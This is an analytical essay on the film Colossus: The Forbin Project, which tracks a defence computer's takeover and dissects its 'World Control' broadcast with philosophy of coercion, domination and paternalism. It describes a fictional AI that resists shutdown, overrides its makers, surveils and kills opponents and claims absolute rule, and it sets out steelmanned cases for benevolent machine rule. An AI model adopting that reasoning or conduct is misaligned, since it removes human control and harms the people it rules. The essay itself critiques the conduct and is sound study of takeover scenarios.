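# The "World Control" Speech in Colossus: The Forbin Project and Its Case for Rule by Machine

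## The film and the events that lead to the broadcast

*Colossus: The Forbin Project* is a 1970 American science-fiction film in which a defence computer takes over the nuclear weapons of the United States and the Soviet Union, then tells the world on television and radio how it intends to use them. Its address opens, "This is the voice of World Control". It promises people peace and plenty if they obey, threatens them with death if they do not, and gives reasons why they should accept. Writers on AI takeover, in which an AI system gains decisive power over humanity against humanity's will or without its control, have since used the scene in their own arguments.

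Joseph Sargent directed the film for Universal. James Bridges based the screenplay on *Colossus* (1966), the first novel by D. F. Jones, who was a naval commander in the Second World War according to the publisher Hachette Australia. Eric Braeden plays Dr Charles Forbin, who designed the computer. SF Encyclopedia's *Colossus, the Forbin Project* notes that Paul Frees voiced the computer uncredited. Sargent borrowed from documentary, and RetroZap's *Colossus* points to the overlapping dialogue and to sound that the microphone seems to have picked up by accident. Much of the computer equipment on the set was real, on loan from the manufacturer Control Data Corporation.

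*The Forbin Project*, a catalogue page from the broadcaster Turner Classic Movies (TCM), lists *The Day the World Changed Hands* as a working title and gives 4 May 1970 as the New York opening. The film did badly at first, taking about $309,000 by October in the cinemas that the trade press tracked, on a budget of roughly $2 million. TCM's *Colossus*, a later festival note, mentions the lack of major stars and a premise ahead of its time, and adds that the film later found a cult following. In 1980 the magazine *Cinefantastique* ranked it second among the films of the decade, behind *The Exorcist*.

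### A machine nobody can switch off

The film begins with Forbin alone inside the computer. In *KLAATU YOU (41)*, Weidenbaum (2020) describes a largely wordless walk past banks of equipment and over a retractable bridge, with the gleam of a new parent in Forbin's eye. Colossus sits inside the Rocky Mountains with its own nuclear reactor and a radioactive moat. Once Forbin leaves, nobody can reach it, including the people who built it.

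The builders made the defence computer impossible for its operators to switch off because an enemy agent might otherwise manage it too. SFFWorld's *Colossus by D. F. Jones*, a review of the novel, acknowledges that safeguards would have made the machine vulnerable, and describes the explanation as plausible but not very impressive.

The President then announces to the world that a machine has been responsible for defending the West since 3 a.m. Sci Fi Film Fiesta (2020), a blog that goes through the film scene by scene, quotes the speech at length. The President says Colossus will decide from the facts alone whether an attack is coming, and will choose and fire its own weapons. He says it has no emotions and cannot act "so long as there is no threat", but Colossus also judges what counts as a threat. The President looks forward to an end to war and famine and to a "human millennium", a phrase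 Colossus reuses in the broadcast. Forbin tells the audience that Colossus is not capable of creative thought.

Almost at once, Colossus reports the existence of Guardian, a Soviet counterpart that American intelligence had missed. It then asks to be connected to Guardian, although nobody had programmed it to ask. The request sounds so much like an order that Forbin first suspects a staff prank. The President agrees to the link because it might reveal what the Soviet machine can do. The two computers start with simple arithmetic, soon reach mathematics that no one in the room can follow, and settle on a language that only they understand. *Colossus*, a page on a University of Southern California site, points out that the film reached cinemas a few months after UCLA and Stanford made the first computer-to-computer connection on ARPANET, the forerunner of the internet.

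Both governments, now worried about their secrets, cut the link together. Colossus replies that action will be taken. The President tells it to obey its superiors. Each machine then launches a missile at the other's country, Colossus at an oil complex in Siberia and Guardian at an air force base in Texas. The Americans restore their end of the link, and Colossus shoots down the missile heading for Texas. The Soviet side is too slow, according to *Overview — Colossus*, an article on the film-design site Sci-fi Interfaces, and the other missile destroys the complex and a nearby town.

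The number of dead is uncertain. *Overview — Colossus* puts it in the hundreds of thousands, while the radio bulletin that Sci Fi Film Fiesta transcribes gives a figure of perhaps six thousand. The bulletin is part of a cover story and could understate the toll, but it calls the place a small town, so the lower figure is easier to believe. In the cover story, the Soviets blame a meteorite and the Americans a faulty missile test, so most of the people who later hear Colossus speak have not been told the truth about what it has already done.

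### The failed revolt

Forbin flies to Rome to meet Dr Kuprin, who built Guardian, hoping they can talk where no machine is listening. Colossus notices his absence and demands to know where he is, and the staff eventually tell it. It orders Forbin home and, by threatening Moscow with a missile, forces Soviet agents to kill Kuprin. When Forbin asks why, Colossus answers that one designer is enough and Kuprin had become redundant, as the blog Musings of a Middle-Aged Geek (2024) recounts.

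From then on Colossus watches Forbin day and night through cameras in every room. Forbin wins one concession, time alone with a colleague, Dr Cleo Markham, who poses as his mistress. Colossus asks how many nights a week he requires sex, rejects "every night" as a want rather than a requirement, and accepts four. It then switches off the bedroom camera on those nights. The scene is comic, but it is also the clearest example before the broadcast of Colossus bargaining with a human being. Colossus keeps its side of the bargain, while Forbin and Markham use the private hours to plan against it.

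Forbin judges that the machine is too well protected to attack directly and that its real power lies in the missiles. Technicians in both countries will therefore replace the warheads' triggers with dummies as each missile comes up for servicing, which would take three years. Colossus then appears to make the job easier. It acquires a voice, announces that it and Guardian are now one, and orders the two governments to aim their missiles at the countries it does not yet control. Every warhead must now go in for servicing, so the plotters can work much faster. The President remarks that without its weapons Colossus is "just a souped-up adding machine".

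The programmers also try a quicker plan, feeding Colossus a program that looks like a routine test but is meant to overload it. Colossus detects the attempt while playing chess with Forbin. It has the people responsible shot (two, according to TCM) and orders that their bodies stay in view for twenty-four hours before cremation. The trigger swapping continues, and until the broadcast the plotters wrongly believe that Colossus has not noticed it.

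### What Colossus controls by then

By this point the takeover is largely complete, though most people have not heard of it. Colossus commands both superpowers' missiles. It has shown that it will fire them, and no one can reach it to turn it off. It monitors electronic communications worldwide and has absorbed its only rival.

Colossus relies on people to do its physical work. They killed Kuprin, shot the programmers, installed the cameras and built the voice to the machine's design, and they have to realign the missiles one by one. Soldiers and police carry out its orders because they fear what will follow if they refuse, as Musings of a Middle-Aged Geek observes. Colossus also cannot see everything. It lost track of Forbin on the way to Rome and had to ask where he was. It can keep itself running without human help, as Forbin boasted when it was switched on, but it cannot expand without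 a workforce.

Colossus wants to extend itself. It produces plans for a larger computer inside the island of Crete and leaves the humans to work out how to move the half million people who live there. Sci Fi Film Fiesta and *Overview — Colossus* place this before the broadcast, while Musings of a Middle-Aged Geek has Forbin learn of it only afterward. Such a project needs far more cooperation than a few frightened officials can supply. Until the broadcast, Colossus has ruled through two governments that hid its rule. A worldwide address lets it threaten everyone directly and also offer them something, which it has hardly tried before. The film never states this motive, but it fits what the machine has and what it lacks.

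### How the film stages the broadcast

Colossus words its order for the broadcast like an engineering request. It requires all commercial television and radio transmitters in the world to be tied into its system by ten o'clock on Friday, when it will state its "intentions for the future of mankind". Engineers comply, and the audience cannot choose whether to listen.

Colossus has only recently acquired a voice. For most of the film it communicates in text that runs across a large four-sided display, much like the news ticker in Times Square. Electronic processing strips Frees's lines of human warmth, which suits a machine whose makers advertised it as free of fear, hate and envy. The voice keeps the same tone through the speech's threats and promises.

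Sargent cuts between the speech and crowds who have gathered in open spaces to hear it. One shot shows a boy in a Colossus T-shirt. *Overview — Colossus* jokes that the machine has sold out and gone mainstream, while Musings of a Middle-Aged Geek wonders whether the boy got the shirt when the computer was still a national triumph or is wearing it now in support. Either way, the shot includes someone who might welcome the new ruler. When Colossus interrupts its speech to set off two warheads in their silos, the world watches live. For the explosion, Sargent used footage of "Ivy Mike", the American fusion test of November 1952.

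Accounts of the film differ on where the broadcast ends. In *Musings of a Middle-Aged Geek*, the world hears the threat and sees the explosions, and Colossus makes its claims about a human millennium and the illusion of freedom afterwards, speaking to Forbin in the laboratory in front of the staff. *Sci Fi Film Fiesta* and *Overview — Colossus* print all of this as one address. The second version is probably right, because the words announcing the end of the broadcast come after the passage on freedom in the *Sci Fi Film Fiesta* transcript. Forbin hears that passage in the laboratory at the same time as the rest of the world, which would explain the confusion. Only the closing exchange, about whether Forbin will come to love the machine, is between the two of them.

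### The novel

Bridges kept the outline of Jones's story and some of its sentences, most clearly in the President's announcement. The Kirkus review of the novel quotes the line that makes the defence of the free world "the responsibility of a machine", and the film repeats it almost word for word but changes the hour from eight o'clock to three. The assurance that Colossus cannot act in a fit of temper also comes from the novel, as a passage in SFFWorld's review confirms.

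The broadcast may also have come from the book. In summaries of the novel, Colossus announces to the world that it has taken control, so the idea of a world address seems to be Jones's. The source of the wording is less clear. Dellinger (2019), in *The Colossus Trilogy by D. F. Jones*, says that the machine uses Forbin as its spokesman but does not quote any announcement. Neither does SFFWorld or the blog Probe/Search, which prints several other passages from the book. None of the three mentions the name "World Control". Without the text of the chapter containing the announcement, the phrase could be Jones's or Bridges's.

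Other differences between the novel and the film are clearer. Jones's Forbin has doubts about Colossus from the start, while the President is in a hurry to switch it on. The film's Forbin is proud of the machine and wanted it to be the impartial reasoner without feelings that it is, so the person who refuses its rule at the end is also the one most responsible for it. In the book, Colossus communicates by teletype before it gets a voice, and the conspirators pass messages by courier. Probe/Search describes this as an improvement on the film, in which officials discuss the sabotage in a White House room full of telephones and screens that Colossus can reach. The new computer's site is the Isle of Wight in the novel and Crete in the film. Bridges may have added the attempt to overload the machine. A trivia item that fans repeat in the forum thread *Colossus* (Pow, Krel and Brewster, 2019) places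 it in Jones's first sequel and not in the original book, though this is weak evidence.

The punishment for the sabotage also differs between the novel and the film. In the novel, the tampering prevents Colossus from setting off the warhead in the American silo, so it fires a Soviet missile at the silo instead. Summaries add that it then destroys Los Angeles, and Dellinger says the city is vaporized. Probe/Search also mentions the destruction, but directly after a sentence about the film, so it is unclear which version it means. It cannot mean the film, because Forbin goes back to work in Los Angeles after the explosions in that version. The city is therefore probably destroyed in the novel, although Dellinger is not always reliable about the first book. He sets the whole trilogy in the late twenty-second century, while Probe/Search finds clues in the first book that place it in the 1990s.

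The same caution applies to the last line. In both versions Colossus predicts that Forbin will come to love it, and Forbin answers "Never!" The film ends there, with the machine in charge and, according to SF Encyclopedia, likely to stay that way. Dellinger's account of the novel gives the same defiant answer, but other summaries report that Jones then repeats the word with a question mark. Both could be correct if Forbin shouts the first and only thinks the second, but none of these accounts reproduces the final page. If the novel does include the question mark, its Forbin begins to doubt his refusal as he makes it, and Bridges left that doubt out of the film.

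## The argument of the broadcast, step by step

### The text and its variants

Fans and reviewers have transcribed the broadcast many times, and their versions differ in small ways. The version on the film database IMDb is the fullest and the only one that gives the locations of the two warheads. Some plot summaries quote Colossus as offering "the peace of unburied dead", but the transcripts on IMDb, TCM, *Overview — Colossus* and Sci Fi Film Fiesta all have "unburied death". These four transcripts are probably not all independent, since TCM and *Overview — Colossus* share an ungrammatical phrase ("will be seen the most natural state of affairs") that suggests a common source. Still, no transcript has "dead", so "death" is almost certainly right.

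The transcripts also differ in a way that changes the meaning of a line near the end, where Colossus compares rule by a machine with rule by other people. In the IMDb text, Colossus calls machine rule "not as bad for humankind". The other transcripts have "not as bad for human pride", a much narrower claim. This second version is more likely, because the sentence before it is also about pride.

*Evil AI @ The Movies* (Pynadath, 2007) describes Colossus telling the whole world that people will come to love it. But in Frame Rated's film review, *Colossus*, the broadcast also ends before that line, which supports the view that Colossus says it only to Forbin.

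### What Colossus tells the world

Colossus opens with a choice between a peace in which people have plenty and one in which they are dead, with nobody left to bury them. A world without people has no wars, so Colossus could count its purpose as fulfilled either way. It does not mention a third possibility, that people might go on living as before.

Colossus next says that its makers built it to prevent war and that "this object is attained". That is true if war means fighting between states, because Colossus now commands both superpowers' missiles. It is harder to accept if war includes destroying a town with a nuclear weapon, since only the two machines do that in the film. And if Colossus has already prevented war, the rest of the speech needs some further reason for it to take absolute authority over everyone.

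It finds one in human nature. Man is "his own worst enemy", Colossus says, and it will change this because "I will restrain man".

At this point the machine interrupts itself to announce that the United States and the Soviet Union have tried to obstruct it. It names one missile in Death Valley, California, and another in Ukraine, and detonates both warheads in their silos. RetroZap describes a single missile and hundreds of deaths, but the transcript clearly has two missiles. *Colossus and the Singularity* (Fehlinger, 2001), a post to a mailing list for technology enthusiasts, adds that the American explosion kills Grauber, the head of the CIA.

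TCM's synopsis calls the explosions retaliation for the sabotage. Colossus calls them a lesson, and says it has "allowed this sabotage to continue until now". This admission is damaging because Colossus could have exposed the plot as soon as it noticed it, perhaps without killing anyone, but seems to have waited until it had an audience.

Colossus justifies the killing only after the explosions. It says that it had to destroy thousands of people to establish control and to prevent millions of later deaths. It predicts that people will come to defend it out of self-interest, and it promises to solve famine, overpopulation and disease. It says that it will extend itself into more machines and that Forbin will supervise their construction. It then dismisses the loss of freedom as a loss of pride and tells its listeners that their choice is simple.

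### What it takes from the President

Much of this argument comes from the President's address at the start of the film. He also thinks people are too dangerous to be left in charge of nuclear weapons. In the Sci Fi Film Fiesta transcript, he says that everyone makes mistakes but that man can no longer risk making them. He calls the machine's decisions superior to any that humans can make. He hopes for a "human millennium", but says that "first there must be peace", as quoted by Frame Rated.

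| | The President | Colossus |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The trouble with people | They make mistakes | They are their own worst enemy |
| When the machine acts | Only when there is a threat | Whenever people disobey |
| Whom it has charge of | The United States and the free world | Everyone |
| How the "human millennium" comes | People join together to work for it | Colossus solves the problems, using more machines |

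The second row is the most important. Once Colossus decides that humanity is the threat, the President's condition no longer limits it, because the threat lasts as long as there are people. Colossus can take over and still meet the condition by applying it to a much larger enemy than the President had in mind.

The last row shows a change in people's role. The President asks them to pledge their time and energy to ending war and famine. In the broadcast, Forbin gets a job, and everyone else has nothing to do except obey.

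In a column for the magazine Reactor, Wallace (2026) argues that the film is mainly about leaders who want to escape responsibility for hard decisions. The President's remark to his staff that Colossus will now "take that buck", a reference to President Truman's motto "The buck stops here", supports this reading. He has already accepted that a machine should make the gravest decision in politics, so he has little basis for objecting when it starts making the others.

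### The argument as premises

Put in order, with the unstated steps filled in, the argument runs as follows:

1. Colossus exists to prevent war.
2. If people govern themselves they will keep going to war, and a future war would kill millions.
3. Only absolute authority over people can stop them.
4. Establishing that authority costs thousands of lives, far fewer than it saves.
5. The same authority will end famine, overpopulation and disease.
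6. People give up nothing of comparable value, because freedom is an illusion.
7. Therefore Colossus is right to rule, and people should accept its rule.

Colossus also argues, much more briefly, that people should obey because it will kill those who don't. This argument gives people a reason to comply even if every premise in the list is false, but it gives them no reason to think that Colossus has any right to rule them. Pynadath jokes that an evil AI should reason with people first and fall back on "Obey me and live, or disobey and die" when they fail to follow. In the broadcast, Colossus makes the threat before giving any reasons. From then on, nobody listening can agree or disagree freely, and Colossus could not tell whether people who said they agreed were convinced or just afraid.

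Premise 2 overstates the evidence. Wars are common in history, but Colossus needs a claim about nuclear war between the superpowers, and by 1970 they had avoided one for two decades. Wallace points out that the two governments spend most of the film cooperating, which counts against an "invariable rule". But they cooperate because Colossus frightens them both. Wallace bleakly concludes that we can imagine people giving up war only when something worse threatens them.

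Little in the film supports premise 5. In *Colossus / Unity / World Control, the AI*, Christopher Noessel of the site Sci-fi Interfaces notes that characters talk about the machine's intelligence much more than the film demonstrates it. The best evidence is Forbin's report that the two computers have produced a new statement about gravitation and confirmed a theory of the expanding universe. That is impressive physics, but famine and overpopulation are also problems of politics and distribution. Colossus left the evacuation of Crete to humans, saying only that it could solve the problem if they could not. It also never explains how it would deal with overpopulation, and because it has nuclear weapons and no objection to killing, its solution could include mass killing.

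Even if Colossus could do everything it promises, premise 5 would not support absolute authority, because a machine that knew how to cure diseases could publish the cures without ruling anyone.

### From defending one country to ruling all of them

Premise 1 is close to what the makers of Colossus wanted, but they asked for something narrower. The President gave Colossus the job of detecting and answering attacks, and Forbin added that it could help solve other problems. Neither gave it authority over civilians, even American ones.

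In the article *Colossus: The Forbin Project*, Spencer (2019), an Australian air force officer, describes how the mandate grows. Colossus is charged with protecting people and concludes that the danger to them comes from people, so it moves from managing a country's defence to controlling human behaviour. Spencer blames the designers for thinking that a short mission statement could cover every situation. Writers on AI would call this goal misspecification, which means giving a machine an objective that omits something its makers care about.

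Colossus could reply that defending the United States properly means preventing war everywhere, since a war anywhere might spread there. This is reasonable as strategy, but it does not justify Colossus's claim to authority, because permission to pursue a goal does not include permission to use every means that would help. A guard hired to stop thefts from a shop has no right to lock up the whole town, even though doing so would stop more thefts.

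The President also had no authority over the people of Crete, so he could not have passed any on to a machine. The merger with Guardian adds whatever authority the Soviet government had to give, but that still leaves out every country at which Colossus has just ordered the two powers to aim their missiles. Colossus can hardly base its authority on a mandate from the President, either, since it ignores his orders. When he tried to withdraw permission for the link with Guardian, it fired a missile.

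The original mandate was weak in any case. Fehlinger observes that both governments built their machines in secret, without giving any democratic process a chance to intervene.

### Offer or threat?

Colossus presents its terms as a choice, and "obey me and live" has the form of an offer. The philosopher Robert Nozick proposed a test for distinguishing offers from threats in his essay *Coercion* (1969). Someone who says how they will respond to your action is making a threat if the response would leave you worse off than you would have been in the normal and expected course of events, and an offer if it would leave you better off.

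Before Colossus took over, people who refused to obey a computer went on living. "Disobey and die" is therefore a threat, and "Obey me and live" gives people nothing they did not already have. Ending famine and disease is different because it would leave people better off than before. If Colossus only withheld its cures from people who refused its rule, it would be making an offer, though perhaps a mean one. The broadcast combines this offer with the threat, so people cannot decline the offer without being killed.

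The proposal is still a threat when compared with life before Colossus, because someone who refuses does not go back to that life and its risks. Colossus might argue for this comparison on the grounds that people were heading for nuclear war without its rule, which makes life under it a real improvement. But suppose, for illustration, that each person had a one in ten chance of dying in a nuclear war. Refusing Colossus replaces that chance with near-certain death. The proposal would stop being a threat only if war had been almost sure to kill everyone anyway.

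Colossus could also say that the baseline has changed. It is in charge now and normally kills people who disobey, so letting the obedient live is a kindness. Nozick considered a similar case, in which an owner beats a slave every day and one morning proposes to skip the beating if the slave does a certain task. This is an offer compared with what usually happens, but a threat compared with what morality requires, which is no beating at all. Nozick suggested that when the two baselines differ, we should use the one the recipient prefers. The slave would prefer never to be beaten, and Colossus's subjects would prefer that nobody killed them for disobedience, so by Nozick's test Colossus is threatening them.

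Colossus also leaves unclear how long the obedient would live. In an earlier conversation that Fehlinger transcribes, it tells Forbin that it needs some of man's skills but that "this position may change", and then says, "If you obey me, you will survive". It makes no promise about what would happen after such a change.

Wallace compares the broadcast with the ultimatum in *The Day the Earth Stood Still* (1951), in which the alien Klaatu warns humanity to give up aggression or face destruction. Both are threats by Nozick's test, but Klaatu's is narrower because it is meant only to protect other planets from human violence. He tells people that they may otherwise run their own planet as they like. Colossus claims to be protecting people from themselves.

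### Thousands for millions

The claim about thousands and millions sounds more like a calculation than anything else in the speech, but Colossus never explains how it reached it. As an example with invented numbers, if Colossus kills 10,000 people to establish control and a nuclear war would kill 10 million, the first number is 0.1% of the second. The killings then save as many lives on average as they take if they lower the chance of war by 0.1 percentage points, for example from 5% to 4.9%. With any larger reduction, they save more lives than they take.

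Colossus could argue that it easily meets this very low standard, because small yearly risks add up. If the chance of nuclear war were 1% a year, another invented figure, the chance of at least one war in fifty years would be about 39%. A ruler that removed this risk would save nearly 4 million lives on average. Fehlinger accepts something like this when he writes that, by its own calculus, Colossus has saved many more people than it has killed.

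The sum compares killing 10,000 people with doing nothing, but Colossus had other choices. If the silo explosions account for 2,000 of the deaths, Colossus would have to show that they lower the chance of war by 0.02 percentage points more than a bloodless demonstration would. It could have revealed the sabotage live on air, which would have proved to everyone that plotting was useless. This might have failed, since the two governments went on plotting after Colossus had destroyed a town and had the programmers shot. But the governments had hidden the truth about the town from the public, and Colossus had never tried exposing a plot to the world without killing anyone.

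The sum also leaves out the danger from Colossus itself. Suppose its rule removes a 2% chance of a war between governments that would kill 10 million people, but brings a 3% chance that Colossus kills as many, either to crush a revolt or by mistake. Expected deaths then rise by 100,000, even before counting the 10,000 people it has already killed. The danger is plausible, since Colossus has just threatened the world with "unburied death". If the millions it claims to save include people it would otherwise kill, it is taking credit for not carrying out its own threat.

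Fehlinger notes in the machine's favour that every act of violence answers a human provocation: cutting the link, the meeting in Rome, the overload program, the sabotage. But all of these were attempts to limit or remove its control, so the killings prevent a war only if that control prevents a war, which is unproven. The calculation also sets no fixed limit on how many people Colossus may kill. If Colossus believes that its rule lowers the chance of war by ten percentage points, an estimate nobody else can check, the invented figures would justify killing up to a million people to stay in power.

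Noessel makes a better case for rule by the machine than its own speech does. He puts the death toll of war across human history at between 150 million and 1 billion people. For something that thinks in numbers, he writes, sacrificing a million people to prevent another billion deaths is "a fantastic rate of return". The break-even point is again 0.1%, or about 0.7% with his lower figure. He also argues that we already accept harm and force for good ends, as when we let doctors put needles in us or drag a toddler away from a busy road without asking permission. He thinks the response to climate change shows that evidence alone often fails to move people, so a machine that foresaw a catastrophe might have to coerce them.

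The toddler example is a case of paternalism, which means interfering with people without their consent for their own good. The example works because a toddler cannot understand traffic, but most of the people listening to the broadcast can understand nuclear war, and many have worried about it for years. Noessel sees this difficulty and says that a humane machine would have explained what it foresaw, why it was certain and what the alternatives were. Colossus explains none of these things, even though the whole world is listening.

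Noessel replies mainly from history. He argues that humans avoided nuclear war without a dictator, through public education, fear, patient diplomacy and Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who in 1983 judged a warning of incoming American missiles to be a false alarm. This is strong evidence against premise 3, since people avoided the war without an absolute authority over them. It is weaker evidence against premise 4, because surviving a risk does not show that the risk was small, and Noessel himself says that we made it "just barely". If the chance of war was even a few percent, the simple sum still favours the machine.

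However, Petrov is a worse example for Colossus's argument than the arithmetic suggests, because he prevented a possible catastrophe by distrusting a computer. The builders of Colossus had deliberately left nobody in a position to do that.

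## Freedom, pride and the prediction of love

Colossus expects people to complain that they are losing their freedom, and answers in advance that freedom is an illusion, that people lose only "the emotion of pride", and that rule by a machine hurts human pride less than rule by other humans. The last claim could be true even if the other two are false.

### Is freedom an illusion?

Colossus never explains what it means by freedom. If it means free will, it could be right and still not answer the complaint. Philosophers disagree about whether anyone chooses freely in the deepest sense, but either way, a prisoner has lost a freedom that people outside the prison still have. In *Republican Freedom in Choice, Person and Society*, the philosopher Philip Pettit calls this social freedom and treats it as a separate subject from free will. On his account, other people can reduce it by removing one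 of your options, misleading you about it, or attaching a penalty that makes it worse. Colossus uses the third method when it threatens to kill people who disobey.

Colossus could also mean something political. In 1970 people already lived under governments that could start a nuclear war without asking them, so perhaps they were never free and have nothing to lose. This is partly true, but they still had some freedom to lose. American voters could remove a president, and Soviet citizens could at least hope to outlive their rulers. Nobody can vote Colossus out, and it has its own reactor to keep it running.

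### Pride and the choice of master

If people lose only pride, then the loss is just a feeling, and anyone without the feeling has lost nothing. A shepherd on Crete who has no radio and never hears the broadcast would keep his pride, but Colossus still plans to clear him off the island. In *Domination and Subordination*, Pettit (2026) defines domination as being subject to an agent with the power to interfere at will in your choices. He adds that people can be dominated without knowing it and may learn of it only afterwards. Colossus uses the word "dominated" for life under its rule. On Pettit's view, to be dominated is to be unfree, so Colossus admits the loss of freedom almost immediately after denying it.

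The claim about rule by other humans is more interesting. Obeying another person can be humiliating because it puts you beneath someone who ought to be your equal, and a machine is not your equal in that sense. Niko Kolodny, the philosopher whose work Pettit is answering, provides a theoretical basis for this thought. He thinks people have a claim against being set beneath another person in a social hierarchy, and that only natural persons can be their superiors in this way. He considers it a category mistake to rank an individual below a collective body such as a state. The same reasoning seems to apply to a computer, so Colossus might be able to rule people without making them anyone's inferiors.

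Even so, Kolodny accepts that being subject to an alien power can be objectionable in its own right. Colossus also needs human help to rule. Soldiers shoot the people it condemns, and Forbin will supervise the building of its new machines. Someone who disobeys Colossus will probably face an armed human, so they will have human superiors as well as a mechanical one.

Colossus's comparison between a machine master and a human one also leaves out the option of having no master. Pettit thinks this is possible if laws and social norms protect people well enough to pass what he calls the eyeball test, meaning that they can look each other in the eye without good reason for fear or deference. He acknowledges that a state strong enough to provide this protection could also dominate people. The traditional republican remedy is to divide power between several bodies, but Colossus concentrated it by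 merging with its only rival.

Colossus could fairly reply that dividing power within a country does nothing to stop wars between countries. But this doesn't show that people's objection to being ruled is only pride.

### Restraining man for his own good

Colossus could accept that people lose their freedom and still say that it takes it away for their own good. The philosopher Gerald Dworkin, who wrote the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paternalism*, suggests that X acts paternalistically towards Y when three conditions hold:

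1. What X does interferes with Y's liberty or autonomy.
2. X does it without Y's consent.
3. X does it only because X believes that it will improve Y's welfare or promote Y's interests, values or good.

Colossus meets the first two conditions. The third is doubtful, because when we stop people from killing each other, we normally do it for the sake of the victims. Police who disarm a gunman are protecting the people he might shoot, and a government that wants to launch its missiles is mainly a danger to people in other countries. Colossus also wants to stay in control, a motive that has nothing to do with anyone's welfare.

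Colossus gets around this by saying that "man is his own worst enemy", which makes humanity sound like one person who keeps hurting himself. But in a nuclear war, a few people give the orders and millions of others die. Dworkin counts a ban on making cigarettes as paternalism, even though it restricts manufacturers for the sake of smokers, because the smokers consent to the risk. He doesn't count a ban on polluting the air as paternalism, because the people who breathe the air have not agreed to the harm. Nuclear war is much more like pollution in this respect.

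Treating humanity as one person gives Colossus a much wider mandate. Protecting people from each other might justify taking the missiles away from anyone who could fire them, which Colossus has already done by the time it speaks, but it would not require commanding a shepherd on Crete. If "man" is a single patient, Colossus's mandate covers the shepherd too. Killing thousands to save millions also starts to look like surgery. But a patient who loses a finger to save a hand still has the hand, while the people Colossus kills get nothing in return.

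The wider mandate is also harder to defend. According to Dworkin, Mill placed the burden of proof on those who oppose interference when the person is a child, and on those who want to interfere when the person is an adult of sound mind. Most of the people listening to Colossus are adults of sound mind, so on Mill's view Colossus would have to justify interfering with them.

The most promising form of paternalism for Colossus is the one Dworkin calls weak. A weak paternalist overrules people's choice of means when those means are likely to defeat their own ends. Colossus could say that people want to survive but have chosen an arms race that will probably kill them. But people also want to govern themselves, and when Colossus dismisses this as pride, it tells them what to value, which Dworkin calls strong paternalism.

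Mill imagines a man about to cross a damaged bridge. If we can't warn him because we don't share a language, a soft paternalist would hold him back just long enough to find out whether he knows about the damage, then let him go if he does and still wants to cross. Colossus can speak to the whole world at once, so it could easily give a warning and wait for a response. It has to be a hard paternalist, who would sometimes stop the man even after he understood the danger.

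### The best case for a machine guardian

Noessel's case for coercion in *Colossus / Unity / World Control, the AI* includes better examples than the toddler near a busy road. We carry an unconscious person out of a smoke-filled building without asking, and we intervene when addiction makes someone a danger to themselves or others. Addiction is the closest match to the arms race, because an addict can understand the danger and still fail to stop.

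But these interventions are meant to end. The unconscious person wakes up, and a good treatment programme tries to give addicts back control of their lives. Dworkin mentions a similar justification for paternalism, that restricting someone's autonomy now can protect it in the long run. Colossus could say that a nuclear war would end everyone's autonomy for good. However, Mill used this kind of reasoning to argue that people should not be able to sell themselves into slavery, and Colossus demands permanent obedience.

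Noessel insists that he is not defending authoritarianism, and he thinks no human ruler could use these exceptions to justify brutal control. He suggests that a superintelligence might have a slightly better claim because, presumably, it could see much further ahead, could test many more plans before choosing one, and would have no selfish stake beyond achieving its goals.

Colossus does not clearly live up to the first two. Noessel himself points out that the Soviets said they were trying to restore the link with Guardian when the missile hit Siberia, but could not do it in time. Either Colossus failed to foresee this, or it knew and let the missile land anyway, which would make its foresight frightening.

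Colossus has no selfish interest in wealth or praise, but that is only limited reassurance. It needs power to prevent war, so it has a reason to hold on to power just as a vain dictator does, though a human dictator might eventually tire or die. Noessel lists the ways Colossus improves itself and seizes resources, and calls this instrumental convergence, the thesis that very different final goals favour the same intermediate steps.

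Even if Colossus has all three advantages, it still needs to show that they give it a right to rule. *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (Rost, 2026) cites the political philosopher David Estlund, who calls inferring such a right from greater expertise the "expert/boss fallacy". A doctor may know far better than you what you should eat, but that does not entitle the doctor to make you eat it.

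Rost also describes a view more favorable to Colossus, that of the philosopher Joseph Raz. Raz held that an authority is legitimate when following its directives helps people act on reasons they already have. They need not understand how it reaches its decisions as long as they can judge its record for themselves. Colossus seems to appeal to its future record when it says that "time and events will strengthen my position". But under Colossus, people would hear about that record over transmitters the machine controls, and they would risk death if they acted on an unfavorable judgment.

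Noessel's remedy is for the machine to explain itself, as we would to a toddler we had just snatched from the roadside. Rost doubts this would always work, because people may be unable to follow the reasoning of something far more intelligent than they are. That is a weak excuse for Colossus, which could give its estimate of the chance of war and the main evidence for it in a few minutes of airtime, even if no one could follow its mathematics.

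### A kind master

Even if Colossus explained everything, kept its promises and never killed anyone again, Pettit would still say that people were unfree. He compares freedom to a set of open doors. If a doorkeeper can shut any of them whenever he likes, you go through only because he lets you. The Romans said the same about a slave with a kindly master. The slave might do as he pleased for years, but he always depended on the master's goodwill.

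Forbin has real privacy during his nights with Markham, but only because Colossus allows it, and Colossus can switch the camera back on.

Sparrow (2023), in *Friendly AI will still be our master*, applies Pettit's theory to a benevolent superintelligence and concludes that "the pets of kind owners are still pets". He thinks power is compatible with freedom only when it is "hostage to reason", which means that the ruler must justify itself in terms people accept and that people must be able to stop it if they are not convinced. Sparrow requires more than Noessel does. A full explanation from Colossus would meet the first requirement, but its builders made the second impossible when they sealed it inside a mountain.

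Luck (2024), in *Freedom, AI and God*, accepts that such a machine would dominate us but questions whether this would always be bad. He notes that Sparrow's argument would also give us a reason to hope that God does not exist, since a perfectly good God could interfere in our choices and we could not stop him. Luck imagines a decadent future humanity that plans to attack every alien civilisation that might threaten its comfort. The attack goes ahead if humanity's friendly AI cannot act against human interests, but an AI that can do so prevents it. The second AI dominates humanity, but the future it brings about is clearly better.

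This is a serious objection to Sparrow, and it fits Colossus better than the toddler example does, because the AI is protecting others from harm. But Luck accepts domination only by an agent that leaves people as much freedom as possible and interferes only when that is right, and he is not confident that a superintelligence would be one. Colossus demands absolute authority and thinks freedom is an illusion, so it has no reason to leave people as much of it as it can.

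### Self-interest and love

Colossus predicts that people will come to defend it with a fervour based on "the most enduring trait in man: self-interest". It separately tells Forbin that people will come to love it. In *Evil AI @ The Movies*, Pynadath expects respect and awe but thinks the prediction of love is too optimistic, though he grants that the appeal to self-interest has some logic.

If Colossus ended famine and disease, people would have a lot to lose from its fall, and those who worked for it would have even more. Keith Roysdon, writing in CrimeReads' *The forgotten 1970 thriller that warned us about AI* (2026), takes the boy in the Colossus T-shirt for a fan, but finds it more insidious that somebody is making the shirts and people are buying them. The boy's shirt is weak evidence for the prediction that people will come to love Colossus, since he put it on before he heard the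 terms. The seller is a better example of someone with a stake in Colossus, because he can profit from it without admiring it.

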